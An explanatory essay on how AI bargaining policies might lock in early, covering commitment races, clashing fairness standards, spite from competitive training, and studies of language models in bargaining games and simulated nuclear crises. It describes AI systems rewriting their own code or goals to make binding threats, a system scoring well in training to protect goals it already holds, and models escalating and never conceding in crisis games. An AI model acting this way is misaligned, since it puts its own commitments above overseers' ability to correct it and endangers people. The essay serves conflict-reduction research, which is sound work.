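# Early lock-in of AI bargaining policies and the case for urgent conflict-reduction work

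## Bargaining between AI systems and the argument for acting early

If several powerful AI systems exist at the same time, in the hands of different companies or states, they will probably have to bargain with each other. They might negotiate over territory, computing power or the terms of a truce. A small group of researchers studies how such negotiations could fail. Some of them think the bargaining behaviour of the first powerful systems may undergo *lock-in*, meaning that it persists because no one can change it any longer or has reason to. They conclude that work on making AI systems less prone to conflict cannot wait, because finding flaws in that behaviour after lock-in would not help.

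The argument comes mainly from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that works to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, and from writers on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. Others in the same circles doubt it. Some expect bargaining behaviour to stay open to revision, and some expect that any system capable of starting a ruinous conflict could also avoid one.

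### A game with a resource worth 100

Two AI systems must divide a resource worth 100. If they simply negotiate, they split it evenly. But before they meet, each can bind itself to demand 60 and to fight if it gets less. If only one does this, the other does best to accept the remaining 40. If both do it, their demands add up to 120, so they fight and each gets 10.

| | B makes no commitment | B commits to 60 |
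|---|---|---|
| **A makes no commitment** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| **A commits to 60** | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

Each side's 10 can be read as an even chance of winning the whole resource, worth 50 on average, minus 40 for the damage.

A and B face a *bargaining problem*, in which all parties prefer some agreement to conflict but disagree about which agreement. Each would rather have 40 than 10, but each would prefer 60. The fight in the bottom right corner is a *costly conflict*, an outcome that every party likes less than some available agreement. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes bargaining problems from collective action problems such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both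 do. Players in that dilemma agree on the outcome they want to reach together and lack only a safe way to reach it, whereas A and B disagree about the outcome itself. Making both more capable would not obviously remove that disagreement.

A *commitment* is a step that binds an agent's later choices. A human negotiator might sign a contract or make a public vow. An AI system might rewrite part of its code, change its values, or build a successor that will hold to the demand. Committing to 60 is a simple example of a *bargaining policy*, an agent's full rule for what it demands, what it accepts and what it does if talks fail, given what it learns about the other side.

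Some commitments are *conditional*, meaning they depend on what the other party has committed to. A could bind itself to split evenly with any partner that follows the same rule and to hold out for 60 against everyone else. Two systems with that rule get 50 each, but a system with that rule still fights one that has committed unconditionally to 60. A could also demand 60 but drop to 40 if it finds that B has also committed to 60. This avoids the fight but gives B a reason to commit to 60.

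### Why well-informed parties with good values can still fight

Suppose that A would use its share to cure disease and B would use its share to restore forests, and that both know every number in the table. Neither wants a fight that destroys 80 of the 100, but A must decide whether to commit without knowing whether B has. If B has not committed, committing raises A's share from 50 to 60. If B has, committing lowers A's share from 40 to 10. Committing therefore gives A more on average whenever A thinks the chance that B has committed is below one in four. At a chance of one in five, A can expect 50 from committing and 48 from holding back. B faces the same choice and may hold the same belief about A, in which case both commit and each gets 10.

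Neither system has miscalculated. DiGiovanni distinguishes the strategy that is best given an agent's uncertainty when it chooses (*ex ante* optimal) from the strategy that turns out to have been best (*ex post* optimal). The intuition that very intelligent systems would never fight, because fighting leaves both worse off, rests on confusing the two. Making war more destructive would also do little to discourage commitment in this game. Even if a fight left both sides with nothing, committing would still be the better choice whenever the chance of meeting another commitment was below one in five.

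DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives an example in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Each system can verify the other's demand only after a delay, which is long enough for both to commit before either sees what the other has done.

A demand for 60 need not come from greed, either. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, points out that an agent may refuse offers below its own standard of fairness so that others cannot exploit it, and that two agents may hold different standards. He draws an analogy to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments came close to a full nuclear war even though they would have regarded it as a moral catastrophe. The crisis ended in a settlement, so it is poor evidence about how often bargaining fails, but it shows that a shared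 horror of war does not guarantee that the two sides will avoid it.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* builds on the political scientist James Fearon's work on the causes of war and describes three main ways that rational agents can end up in costly conflict. One is incompatible commitments. Another is private information. Suppose B would win a fight nine times in ten, but A believes the odds are even. Fighting is worth 50 to B (90 minus the damage of 40), so B turns down an offer of 40 that A thinks is generous. B can tell A how strong it is, but a weaker B would make the same claim. The third is an inability to commit to peace. If B will soon be much stronger, A may prefer to fight now because B can't commit to holding back later.

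AI systems might handle these last two problems better than people do. Clifton suggests they could let a counterpart inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. These methods are less effective against incompatible commitments, because agents will sometimes have to choose a commitment before they know the other side's, no matter how good they become at proving what they have committed to.

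### The argument in five premises

The game shows that such a conflict is possible. The case for urgent work needs a good deal more, and it helps to set out the whole argument as five premises:

1. Several powerful AI systems will bargain with each other over high stakes.
2. Parts of their bargaining policies will be set early.
3. Those parts will outlast the chance to correct them.
4. Some of what is set will be prone to conflict.
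5. Work done now can improve it in a direction known to be good, and later work could not do as well.

The claim that several AI systems will bargain over high stakes is a forecast, and it will be wrong if one system or coalition gets so far ahead that it has no equals to bargain with. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) accepts that a single dominant actor would make conflict less likely, at least once it had achieved dominance. But he doubts that the analysis is so simple, because scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are safest.

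Whether bargaining policies form early is also an empirical question that depends on how developers build AI systems. A developer could write an explicit rule, or a system could commit itself to a policy. Training could also produce a *bargaining disposition*, a tendency such as spite or risk tolerance that affects bargaining without being an explicit rule. Whether the result lasts beyond the point when developers could correct it is partly an engineering and political question, since it depends on whether they can still retrain or replace the system and whether they would. It is also partly a conceptual question, because an agent with a certain policy may or may not have reason, by its own standards, to give it up.

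Of the five claims, the claim that some of what gets locked in will be prone to conflict has the firmest conceptual support. The 100-unit game shows that rational agents can fight, but there is little evidence on how often real systems would do so. Torges expects trouble mainly between systems that different developers have trained separately, since a system learns to reach agreement with the kinds of partner it met in training. His evidence comes from experiments with people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers from Western university students were usually 42 to 48 per cent, while those across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. People with different upbringings can apparently learn different standards. Studies in which people from different cultures play against one another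 mostly find less cooperation than within a culture, but Torges counts this as weak support, since distrust of strangers would have the same effect.

The last premise contains two claims. The first, that an improvement goes in a direction known to be good, requires a theory of good bargaining. Developing one is largely conceptual work and is easy to get wrong. The ability to make credible commitments lets agents promise peace, but Clifton warns that a partial increase in this ability could embolden them to commit to carrying out threats, and so raise the total losses from conflict. The case for urgency depends on the second claim, that later work could not do as well. This is an empirical comparison between current researchers and later ones, who may have much better AI assistance.

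Since the argument needs all five premises, moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole argument about 17 per cent. A persuasive case for one premise, such as a vivid story about how two AI systems could go to war, therefore does little to establish the conclusion. Even so, a 17 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe can justify a great deal of effort, and the proponents do appeal to the size of the stakes.

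### How the argument developed

In August 2019 Kokotajlo published *The Commitment Races problem*, the post that named the central worry. In a *commitment race*, each agent gains by binding itself before it learns how the other is bound. In his example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts as bullying any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. Both rules recommend an even split in the 100-unit game, but they can recommend different divisions when the two sides' prospects differ. Many years later the systems meet, and the small difference between their definitions leads to all-out war.

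Clifton's research agenda, which CLR published in January 2020 and later writers sometimes date to 2019, framed the worry in terms of game theory and international relations. He expected machine intelligence to change strategic interaction by affecting how well agents can make credible commitments, how easily they can modify themselves or create successors, and how well they can model one another. He asked whether some features that AI systems would need to be transparent to each other had to be settled early in their engineering, but left the question open.

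Torges was more confident about a similar question. He argued that by the time a system is capable enough to notice the problem, development may already have fixed its assumptions about other agents or its preferences over bargaining solutions. He also suggested that today's developers have an advantage over their far-sighted successors. Today's developers want to avoid a war but do not yet know which arrangement would favour them, so they are less divided over which to choose.

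*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a sequence of posts by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), next examined why conflict-specific research might be pointless. The emphasis shifted again in CLR's April 2026 agenda, where DiGiovanni is less concerned with bad demands than with losing the *safe Pareto improvement* as a remedy. This is a change to how agents bargain that leaves each at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. AI systems, or the people who oversee them, might rule it out by making hasty commitments. This is a narrower problem than the lock-in of an entire bargaining policy, and in principle it is easier to prevent, since developers would only have to keep an option open.

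### When conflict-specific work can make a difference

Many people already work on making AI systems more capable and on *intent alignment*, which means that an AI system tries to do what its overseers want. Clifton and colleagues ask what would have to be true for technical work on conflict to add anything to these efforts. They restrict the question to *unendorsed* conflict, which results from decisions that none of the systems' human principals would approve after proper reflection. If people deliberately order their AI systems to start an unjustified war, the problem is those people's motives, which better bargaining research will not fix.

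They find two conditions necessary for conflict research to add anything to alignment research. First, advanced AI systems must sometimes fail to avoid materially damaging conflict. Second, intent alignment must be either insufficient to prevent unendorsed conflict or unnecessary for reducing it. If alignment were both sufficient and necessary, alignment research would already achieve everything conflict research could.

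There are two ways to meet the condition about failing to avoid conflict. The first is that, by the systems' own values, a fight may be no worse than a peaceful agreement, for instance because they are spiteful. Suppose each system in the 100-unit game values an outcome at its own share minus *s* times the other's share, where *s* measures spite. With *s* = 0, both systems prefer any split between 10–90 and 90–10 to a fight. With *s* = 0.6, that range shrinks to the splits between 40–60 and 60–40. With *s* = 1, only the even split is left, and both rate it the same as fighting. With any more spite, no split is acceptable to both. Clifton thinks such extreme spite is unlikely, but milder spite still narrows the range of acceptable deals, which makes every other cause of conflict more dangerous.

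The second way is that systems able to start a costly conflict may be unable to avoid it. Clifton gives three reasons. First, redesigning oneself to be transparent takes time, and a system that stops to do it in a close race may fall fatally behind. Second, the ability to do damage may arrive before the ability to inspect a rival or build a trustworthy successor. Third, very complex agents may be unable to prove how willing they are to fight, because no short summary of the relevant facts exists. The first two reasons link the sequence to the question of timing because they apply mainly early in *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

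Alignment could be insufficient because a system that sincerely tries to serve its overseers may still misjudge a commitment, or misread how they would want it to handle a hard negotiation. Normally it could ask them, but in a fast-moving catastrophe there may be no one to ask. Alignment could be unnecessary because crude changes to training might help even if the system ends up with the wrong goals. Clifton gives the example of training that selects the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, which rewards an agent for harming its rivals even when doing so somewhat lowers its own score. A developer can stop rewarding this behavior without knowing exactly what goals the agent will develop.

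Even if both conditions hold, the work could still wait a decade, because they bear only on whether conflict research can make a difference. A case for starting now has to rest on the separate claims that policies form early and then persist. The sequence itself presents lock-in as one of several ways alignment could fall short. Clifton wants early teams of people and aligned AI systems to start with good enough thinking about bargaining that they avoid catastrophic commitments and can correct the rest as they go. He does not ask researchers to solve bargaining in advance.

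### How confident the proponents are

Proponents of this argument hedge it heavily. Kokotajlo labelled his post "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held" and wrote that he was not calling disastrous commitments the default outcome. A year later he added that he considered the problem one of the most important to be thinking about, which is compatible with thinking the disaster itself improbable. Torges presents his models as illustrations and does not claim robust conclusions from them.

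In a post written to rebut reasons for complacency, DiGiovanni concedes that he expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because aggressive demands are risky and a wider range of counterparts will accept fair ones. But he argues that the usual arguments for optimism are weaker than their proponents believe. For example, committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones settles a dispute only if the other side adopts a compatible rule or adjusts its own policy in response, and the other side may have refused to adjust for fear of exploitation.

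The 2026 agenda has the same structure. DiGiovanni grants that advanced systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help. But he calls this "arguably not overwhelmingly likely" and argues that the stakes are large enough to make raising the probability worth the effort. He also admits that interventions to protect the option could have large, harmful side effects, and that it is unclear how well findings about current models will apply to future ones.

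Given these concessions, early research can help only in cases where capable systems would not avoid catastrophe on their own. If they would avoid it 95 times in 100 (an illustrative figure), early research can remove at most the other five cases. Its value then depends on how bad those cases are and whether they come from mistakes that someone working now could foresee.

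## Which parts of an AI system's bargaining behaviour could harden

Several parts of an agent's bargaining policy could harden, not necessarily at the same time. These are its explicit commitments, its decision theory, its beliefs about how others bargain, its standard of fairness, its response to threats, its preferences (such as spite or a taste for risk) and the rules its developer wrote for it. Some would be much easier to change later than others.

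### Commitments, decision theories and priors

An explicit commitment is the clearest candidate, because it is meant to be permanent. A vow to fight for 60 units influences a rival only if the rival believes that the agent cannot back out, so an agent that wants the vow to work has reason to make backing out impossible. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an advanced system might deliberately rewrite its utility function, the measure of what it is trying to achieve, to bargain, threaten or resist blackmail more effectively. For the change to influence other agents, they would need to see at least part of that function. Training could also produce something close to a commitment without anyone choosing it. Torges suggests that a system could develop a habit of refusing unfair offers through training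 that resembles natural selection, or by imitating people who have that habit.

An agent's decision theory is the rule by which it turns beliefs and preferences into choices. In the 100-unit game, A does best to commit to 60 if it thinks B has a one in five chance of committing regardless of what A does. Now suppose A knows that B is a near-copy of itself and treats its own choice as evidence about B's. If A commits, it expects B to commit too, and each gets 10. If A holds back, it expects B to hold back too, and each gets 50. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but the decision theory determines whether the two systems fight. A system might absorb such a theory from its training data, learn it from rewards in games against copies of itself, or adopt it after reflection. The theory could persist because the agent would use it to judge any switch to another one.

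The agent's *prior* about other bargainers, meaning its beliefs before it has evidence about a particular one, is less visible. Torges points out that in machine learning the prior could come from accidents, such as a neural network's random starting values or the mix of partners it happened to train with. Committing to 60 is worthwhile when the other side is unlikely to have done the same, so a system whose training partners almost never committed would commit. Two systems from equally peaceful training environments could therefore meet and fight, because each would commit expecting the other not to.

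Experience normally corrects a mistaken prior, but evidence about how a rival behaves in a catastrophic crisis is scarce, and the same past behaviour can fit several theories of what the rival will do next. One side may think its threat is credible while the other takes it for a bluff, and both may have reasoned well from their different priors.

### Two fair rules that ask for too much

A *fairness standard* is the rule an agent uses to judge which division of gains is acceptable. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which appeared in Kokotajlo's story of two systems that go to war over a definition of bullying, are both serious proposals for such a rule. Suppose A and B must divide 90 units of computing power. A can use all 90, but B can use at most 45. If they fail to agree, neither gets anything.

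The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains. It splits the units evenly, because 45 × 45 = 2,025 is the largest product possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Here that fraction is two-thirds, so A gets 60 of a possible 90 and B gets 30 of a possible 45.

| Standard | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 45 | 45 |
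| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 60 | 30 |

If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, A demands 60 units and B demands 45, for a total of 105 when only 90 are available.

Neither side is being unreasonable, because each solution satisfies a principle that the other can violate. Under the Nash solution, ruling out options nobody would have chosen does not change the result. The Nash division would still have been even if B could have used all 90 units, so on this view B's limit is irrelevant. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, no one ends up worse off when better outcomes become available while the most that each side could hope for stays the same. The conflict between these principles can be proved mathematically, but which one the agents should give up is not a mathematical question.

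If the agents negotiated over which standard to use, they would face another bargaining problem, because the choice of standard decides who gets the 15 disputed units. Torges concludes that there are "incompatibility problems all the way down". He grants that advanced systems may reason together about what a fair rule would be and settle on one that both can accept, but he sees no guarantee that training will select for systems willing to do this.

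### What happens when separately trained agents meet

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tests this worry with small neural networks. The scenario is that companies train their negotiating systems separately and then release them into the same environment. The paper compares *self-play*, where agents meet the partners they trained with, to *cross-play*, where they meet agents from a separate training run.

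In the simplest bargaining game, two players repeatedly choose between two options. If both choose the first, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. A standard that maximises the total reward favours the first option, and one that maximises the worse-off player's reward favours the second. In a harder game, two agents move around a grid and collect coins. They can take some coins only together, and doing so produces the largest total reward but benefits one agent more than the other. A standard that penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a coin alone.

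In the two comparison games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an ordinary coin game, only one outcome counts as cooperation, and separately trained agents typically managed to cooperate. In the two bargaining games, cross-play went slightly worse than self-play when both agents had the same fairness standard and much worse when they had different ones. When nobody had specified a standard, one learning method settled on different efficient outcomes in different runs of the same game, and agents from those runs then failed to coordinate with each other. Two developers could therefore use the same method and end up with incompatible systems.

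In the harder coin game, agents sometimes mistook a partner's moves for cheating and punished them when the partner was only following a different impartial standard. The researchers scored each pairing on a scale where 0 is a failure to cooperate and 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the standards. Two agents that maximised the total payoff scored 0.82, and two that penalised inequality scored 0.95. Pairs with one agent of each kind scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when the agents swapped standards.

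That last number means that different standards don't always lead to conflict. Conflict probably arises when each agent holds the standard that favours itself. Likewise, in the computing example, if A follows Nash and B follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, A asks for 45 units and B for 30, which leaves 15 unclaimed and causes no conflict. But developers will often have reason to prefer the standard that suits their own system, so the arrangement that leads to conflict may be the more common one.

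Stastny and colleagues also built agents that could switch standards when they saw a partner following a different one. In the arrangement that had scored 0.12, making one player flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player it was. But a flexible agent that meets a rigid one ends up playing by the rigid agent's standard. This gives developers, and agents themselves, a reason to keep a standard fixed even after they understand the danger. It is uncertain how far these results carry over to advanced systems, because the agents were simple, chose between two standards the researchers supplied, and fully knew each other's rewards.

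### Responses to threats

An agent that gives in to every threat invites more of them, so some willingness to retaliate is useful, but training could easily produce too much of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* gives the example of agents that learn to cooperate because any betrayal would bring permanent punishment. Because the threat works, none of them betrays another during training, so the punishment never happens and training doesn't correct it, however excessive it is. The punishment would appear only when an agent met an outsider that broke the rules of cooperation by mistake or had learned different ones.

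A system could also copy excessive retaliation from people. The same work cites a psychological review which found that people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence. An agent might then learn to value the suffering of wrongdoers for its own sake, and would keep punishing even when punishment could no longer deter anyone. Taylor warns in *Measurement Research Agenda* that tests must distinguish this tendency from enforcing useful norms, since the two can look the same in any single case.

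### Preferences and the selection of spite

Taylor also lists tolerance for risk among the traits that make conflict more likely, because fighting usually widens the range of possible results. In the 100-unit game, a fight gives each side an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 40, for an average gain of 10. A cautious agent would value that gamble at less than 10, while an agent that enjoys risk would value it at more than 10 and so give up less to avoid a fight.

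Spite has received more attention. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways in which training could produce it. Spite may make an agent's threats more believable and so win it concessions, or harming others may directly raise its score. The agent may also infer spite from human behaviour, or generalise badly from a harmless lesson. The organisation concentrates on preferences because it expects them to outlast other parts of a policy, since an agent will generally try to preserve what it wants. The argument by Miller and colleagues, in which an agent changes its goals to gain bargaining power, is an exception. Such an agent might make itself more spiteful, because a rival has reason to make generous offers to an opponent that would enjoy a fight.

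Competitive reward is the best-developed of these routes. Suppose a developer trains two agents against each other and keeps whichever scores higher. One move adds 3 points to an agent's own score, while another adds 1 and takes 4 from the opponent. The first move would be better if the developer rewarded each agent's own score. But the second gives a lead of 5 instead of 3, so keeping the winner favours agents that harm their opponents.

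The developer may have no idea what such an agent will end up wanting. It might come to value points, a person's approval, or something else that happened to accompany reward in training. In each case, it has learned that it benefits from depriving a rival of that thing. Similarly, an observer of human evolution could hardly have predicted which proxies for reproductive success people would come to care about, but could have predicted that competition would sometimes make people want to harm one another.

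The argument applies to an early stage of training. Later, a system may understand that it is being trained and score well to protect whatever goal it already has. A spiteful system and a harmless one would then behave alike, so reward could no longer separate them. The crude changes to training that Clifton and colleagues proposed would therefore have to take effect before a system reaches that later stage.

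For this to work, developers must be able to predict roughly which early motives a training method produces, and those motives must shape the final goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk is not confident that either condition holds. If early motives do not affect the final goal, developers would have to choose a less competitive training objective and hope that the system comes to pursue something like it.

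Developers use competitive rewards. *SPIRAL* (2025), for example, trains language models to reason by having them play against themselves in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It is still unclear whether this produces a lasting wish to harm others. The Center on Long-Term Risk ran experiments on whether such training generalises to spite, but had not published them by its 2025 annual review.

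There is better evidence that multi-agent reward changes how language models treat a partner. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained initially cooperative models in three games where selfishness pays in the short run. When each agent learned only from its own reward, the models became greedy in all three games and could exploit even advanced commercial models. This was greed rather than spite, since the agents took more for themselves but need not have valued the other side's loss. The researchers then used a training method that accounts for how each agent's choices affect its partner's incentives. Agents trained this way cooperated with cooperative partners and resisted greedy ones. The greed therefore came from a particular reward scheme, and a developer who knows about the problem can choose another.

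### Rules that developers write

Many developers publish a specification, a document that describes how their models should behave. A specification could require a system never to yield to threats, or to accept only fair terms. Such a rule seems the easiest part of bargaining behaviour to correct, since the developer can edit the text and retrain the model. Correcting it becomes harder once other parties have planned around it, or if it blocks later agreements.

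A written rule also leaves more room for interpretation than it appears to. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 300,000 generated requests that forced models to trade one principle against another. It reports thousands of cases in which a specification contradicted itself or allowed several readings, and it found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI set different priorities. Two companies could both write "insist on fair terms", and training could still give their systems different standards of fairness.

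### What language models do when they bargain

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) contains the largest set of measurements, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 standard games. Cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did, which supports the idea that separate training produces different dispositions.

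Bargaining demands varied much less. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent, close to the human average of 40. OpenAI's newest models offered less. When models from different developers named the share they wanted, their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent, regardless of how often they cooperated in other games. Even two models at the top of that range would together demand only 102 per cent, and most pairs would demand less than 100.

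That is mildly good news, but it does not test the dangerous case. Every impartial standard of fairness gives an even split when two players are in the same position, but the standards give different splits when the players' prospects differ, as in the computing example. A model that reliably claims half of a symmetrical prize may therefore still use a standard that clashes with another model's. Averages can also hide individual clashes.

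Behaviour looks far worse in simulated crises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight options involved some concession, and no model chose any of them, even when losing. The mildest step any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

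Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. If the second explanation is right, that disposition would be worrying in real bargaining. But the models were playing national leaders in scenarios loosely based on the Cold War, and they may have acted as they expected characters in such a story to act. Twenty-one games among three models cannot show which of these explanations is right.

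### How stable the behaviour is

A trait that changes with every new prompt or model version is unlikely to lock in, and much of what researchers have measured does change. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time. In games with a deadline, it won 75 per cent, and its median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 to 900, where 1,000 is full nuclear war. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause. Other agents can also change a model's behaviour. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that models adjust within a few rounds when an opponent changes strategy. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that one cooperative agent could make untrained agents more cooperative through conversation alone.

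A bargaining policy is a rule for responding to circumstances, so behaviour can change sharply while the policy stays the same. Variation of this kind is therefore weaker evidence against lock-in than it seems. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the first nine rounds of a ten-round game and never in the last, when the other side could no longer retaliate. Someone who watched only the early rounds would misjudge the policy. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the final round, though Affonso cannot tell whether it valued cooperation or failed to reason backwards from the end.

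Changes between model versions are more direct evidence against lock-in, because they show developers replacing one disposition with another. Across successive small OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, so model size explains part of the difference. Cooperation in Google's models rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. In an earlier tournament that Payne described, Google's models were ruthless and OpenAI's were highly cooperative, which fits the same reversal. Anthropic's four frontier models, however, all stayed between 69 and 71.5 per cent, so a developer's methods can reproduce a disposition from one version to the next.

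Current bargaining behaviour can therefore change, but Affonso found no deployment framework that tracks or guarantees its stability across versions. If a later version became hard to replace, its bargaining disposition might be whatever that round of training happened to produce.

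## Why agents gain by committing before they understand the situation

A developer's training choices can lock in a bargaining disposition by accident. An agent may also lock in its own policy on purpose, and Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* explains why it may have reason to do so before it knows much about the agents it will face.

### How the race works

The argument is about agents that Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, a word he uses more narrowly than philosophers do. Such an agent picks whatever act has the best expected consequences from now on, regardless of how the situation arose. If a rival has committed to fight unless it gets 60 units, the agent accepts the remaining 40 because fighting would leave it with 10, even though the rival made the commitment to extract the extra units. Kokotajlo therefore calls these agents cowards. He also calls them bullies, because they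 will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. In ordinary life, concern for reputation restrains both tendencies, since giving up lunch money today invites more bullying tomorrow. That concern may have little effect when a single encounter is important enough.

When two such agents meet, the one that commits first controls what the other does. Each therefore wants to commit first, and the surest way to do that is to commit before thinking for long.

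Which agent commits "first" here depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. Suppose A commits to 60 on Monday, and B commits to 60 on Tuesday having learned nothing about A in between. B did not give way because it did not know of A's commitment, so the two will fight. Now suppose A will commit on Friday, and B works this out on Wednesday by studying A's code. B may then give in to a commitment that A has not yet made.

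Learning about a rival is therefore risky for an agent of this kind. It may discover a commitment that it would then yield to, so it has a motive to commit before it looks. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing on a growing pot or ending the game by taking the larger share. Both gain if the pot grows, but each wants to take it just before the other does. Similarly, agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

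Kokotajlo argues that even a capable agent may fail to foresee a disaster and choose a better commitment, because it will weigh the value of further thought against the value of committing early. The advantage of being early will make it commit sooner than it otherwise would, with whatever judgement it has at that point. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because she had no way to bind herself to it. An AI system might be able to bind itself by altering its own code.

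Another objection is that any system that falls for "commit now, before the others do" will fall for many other arguments for acting in haste, and will be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it. The objection also depends on early commitment being a mistake in reasoning, but in the 100-unit game it need not be one.

### The incentive in numbers

Suppose A thinks that B will commit to 60 with probability *q*. With the payoffs of the 100-unit game, A can expect on average:

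- from committing: 60(1 − *q*) + 10*q* = 60 − 50*q*
- from holding back: 50(1 − *q*) + 40*q* = 50 − 10*q*

Committing is better when 10 is greater than 40*q*, which means when *q* is below 0.25, the one-in-four threshold from the opening example. At exactly 0.25, both choices are worth 47.5. The game therefore has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone, in which each agent commits a quarter of the time. Both commit, and therefore fight, one time in sixteen. In the two other equilibria, one side always commits and the other always yields. Neither leads to a fight, but each agent prefers the one in which the other yields.

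Bolder demands make the problem worse. If the only commitment available to either side is a larger one, the same calculation gives these results:

| Demand | Committing pays if *q* is below | Chance of a fight in the mixed equilibrium | Average payoff to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.25 | 6% | 47.5 |
| 70 | 0.50 | 25% | 40 |
| 80 | 0.75 | 56% | 27.5 |

An agent that demands 80 gets more than it would from a smaller demand if nobody opposes it. It also loses less by clashing with a rival that demands 80 than with one that demands less, because yielding would leave it with only 20, compared with 10 from fighting.

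These percentages are not forecasts, because they assume an equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is the best reply to what the other actually does. Each agent has therefore, in effect, guessed the other's strategy correctly. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni doubts that AI bargainers would do so, since they have an incentive not to find out about each other before they commit. A small difference in their beliefs can then determine whether they fight. Two agents that both put *q* at 0.2 always fight, while two that both put it at 0.3 always split the resource evenly.

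### The same problem in economics

Schelling (1956) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

Schelling then imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding, so whoever speaks first wins. But if the two parties bargain by letter, and an offer binds its writer on signing, the letters can cross in the post, leaving both writers stuck with incompatible positions and no sale. He also noticed that the advantage may go to a party whom others know to be out of reach, because no message can deter that party from committing. Kokotajlo made a similar point about learning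 63 years later. The mobilisations of 1914 are a military case of the same pressure to act before the other side.

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, formalized the idea. Two parties make demands at the same time, and if the demands clash, each can still back down but incurs a penalty for doing so. Each party learns the size of its own penalty only after making its demand, and does not learn the other's. When both penalties are high, neither party backs down and they reach no agreement.

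In 2008 the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen added the possibility that an attempt to commit fails, which can make trying irresistible. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, a later paper that builds on their model, reports that aggressive and incompatible attempts by both sides may be unavoidable if negotiators can try to commit only before talks begin and are not certain to succeed. The table above suggests the reason. When a successful commitment captures the whole gain from agreement, a negotiator who holds back gets nothing if the other side's attempt succeeds. Trying therefore loses nothing in that case, and it can win the whole gain if the other side's attempt fails. Both sides therefore try, and if each attempt works half the time, a quarter of negotiations end in conflict.

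Other models are more hopeful, and they help show which assumptions cause the trouble. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) assume that commitments decay at random. The two sides start with incompatible demands but agree once one commitment has lapsed, and the terms are more equal when commitments decay quickly. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2024) finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. AI systems trained separately by different developers may lack that familiarity, and if they can rewrite themselves, their commitments may not decay.

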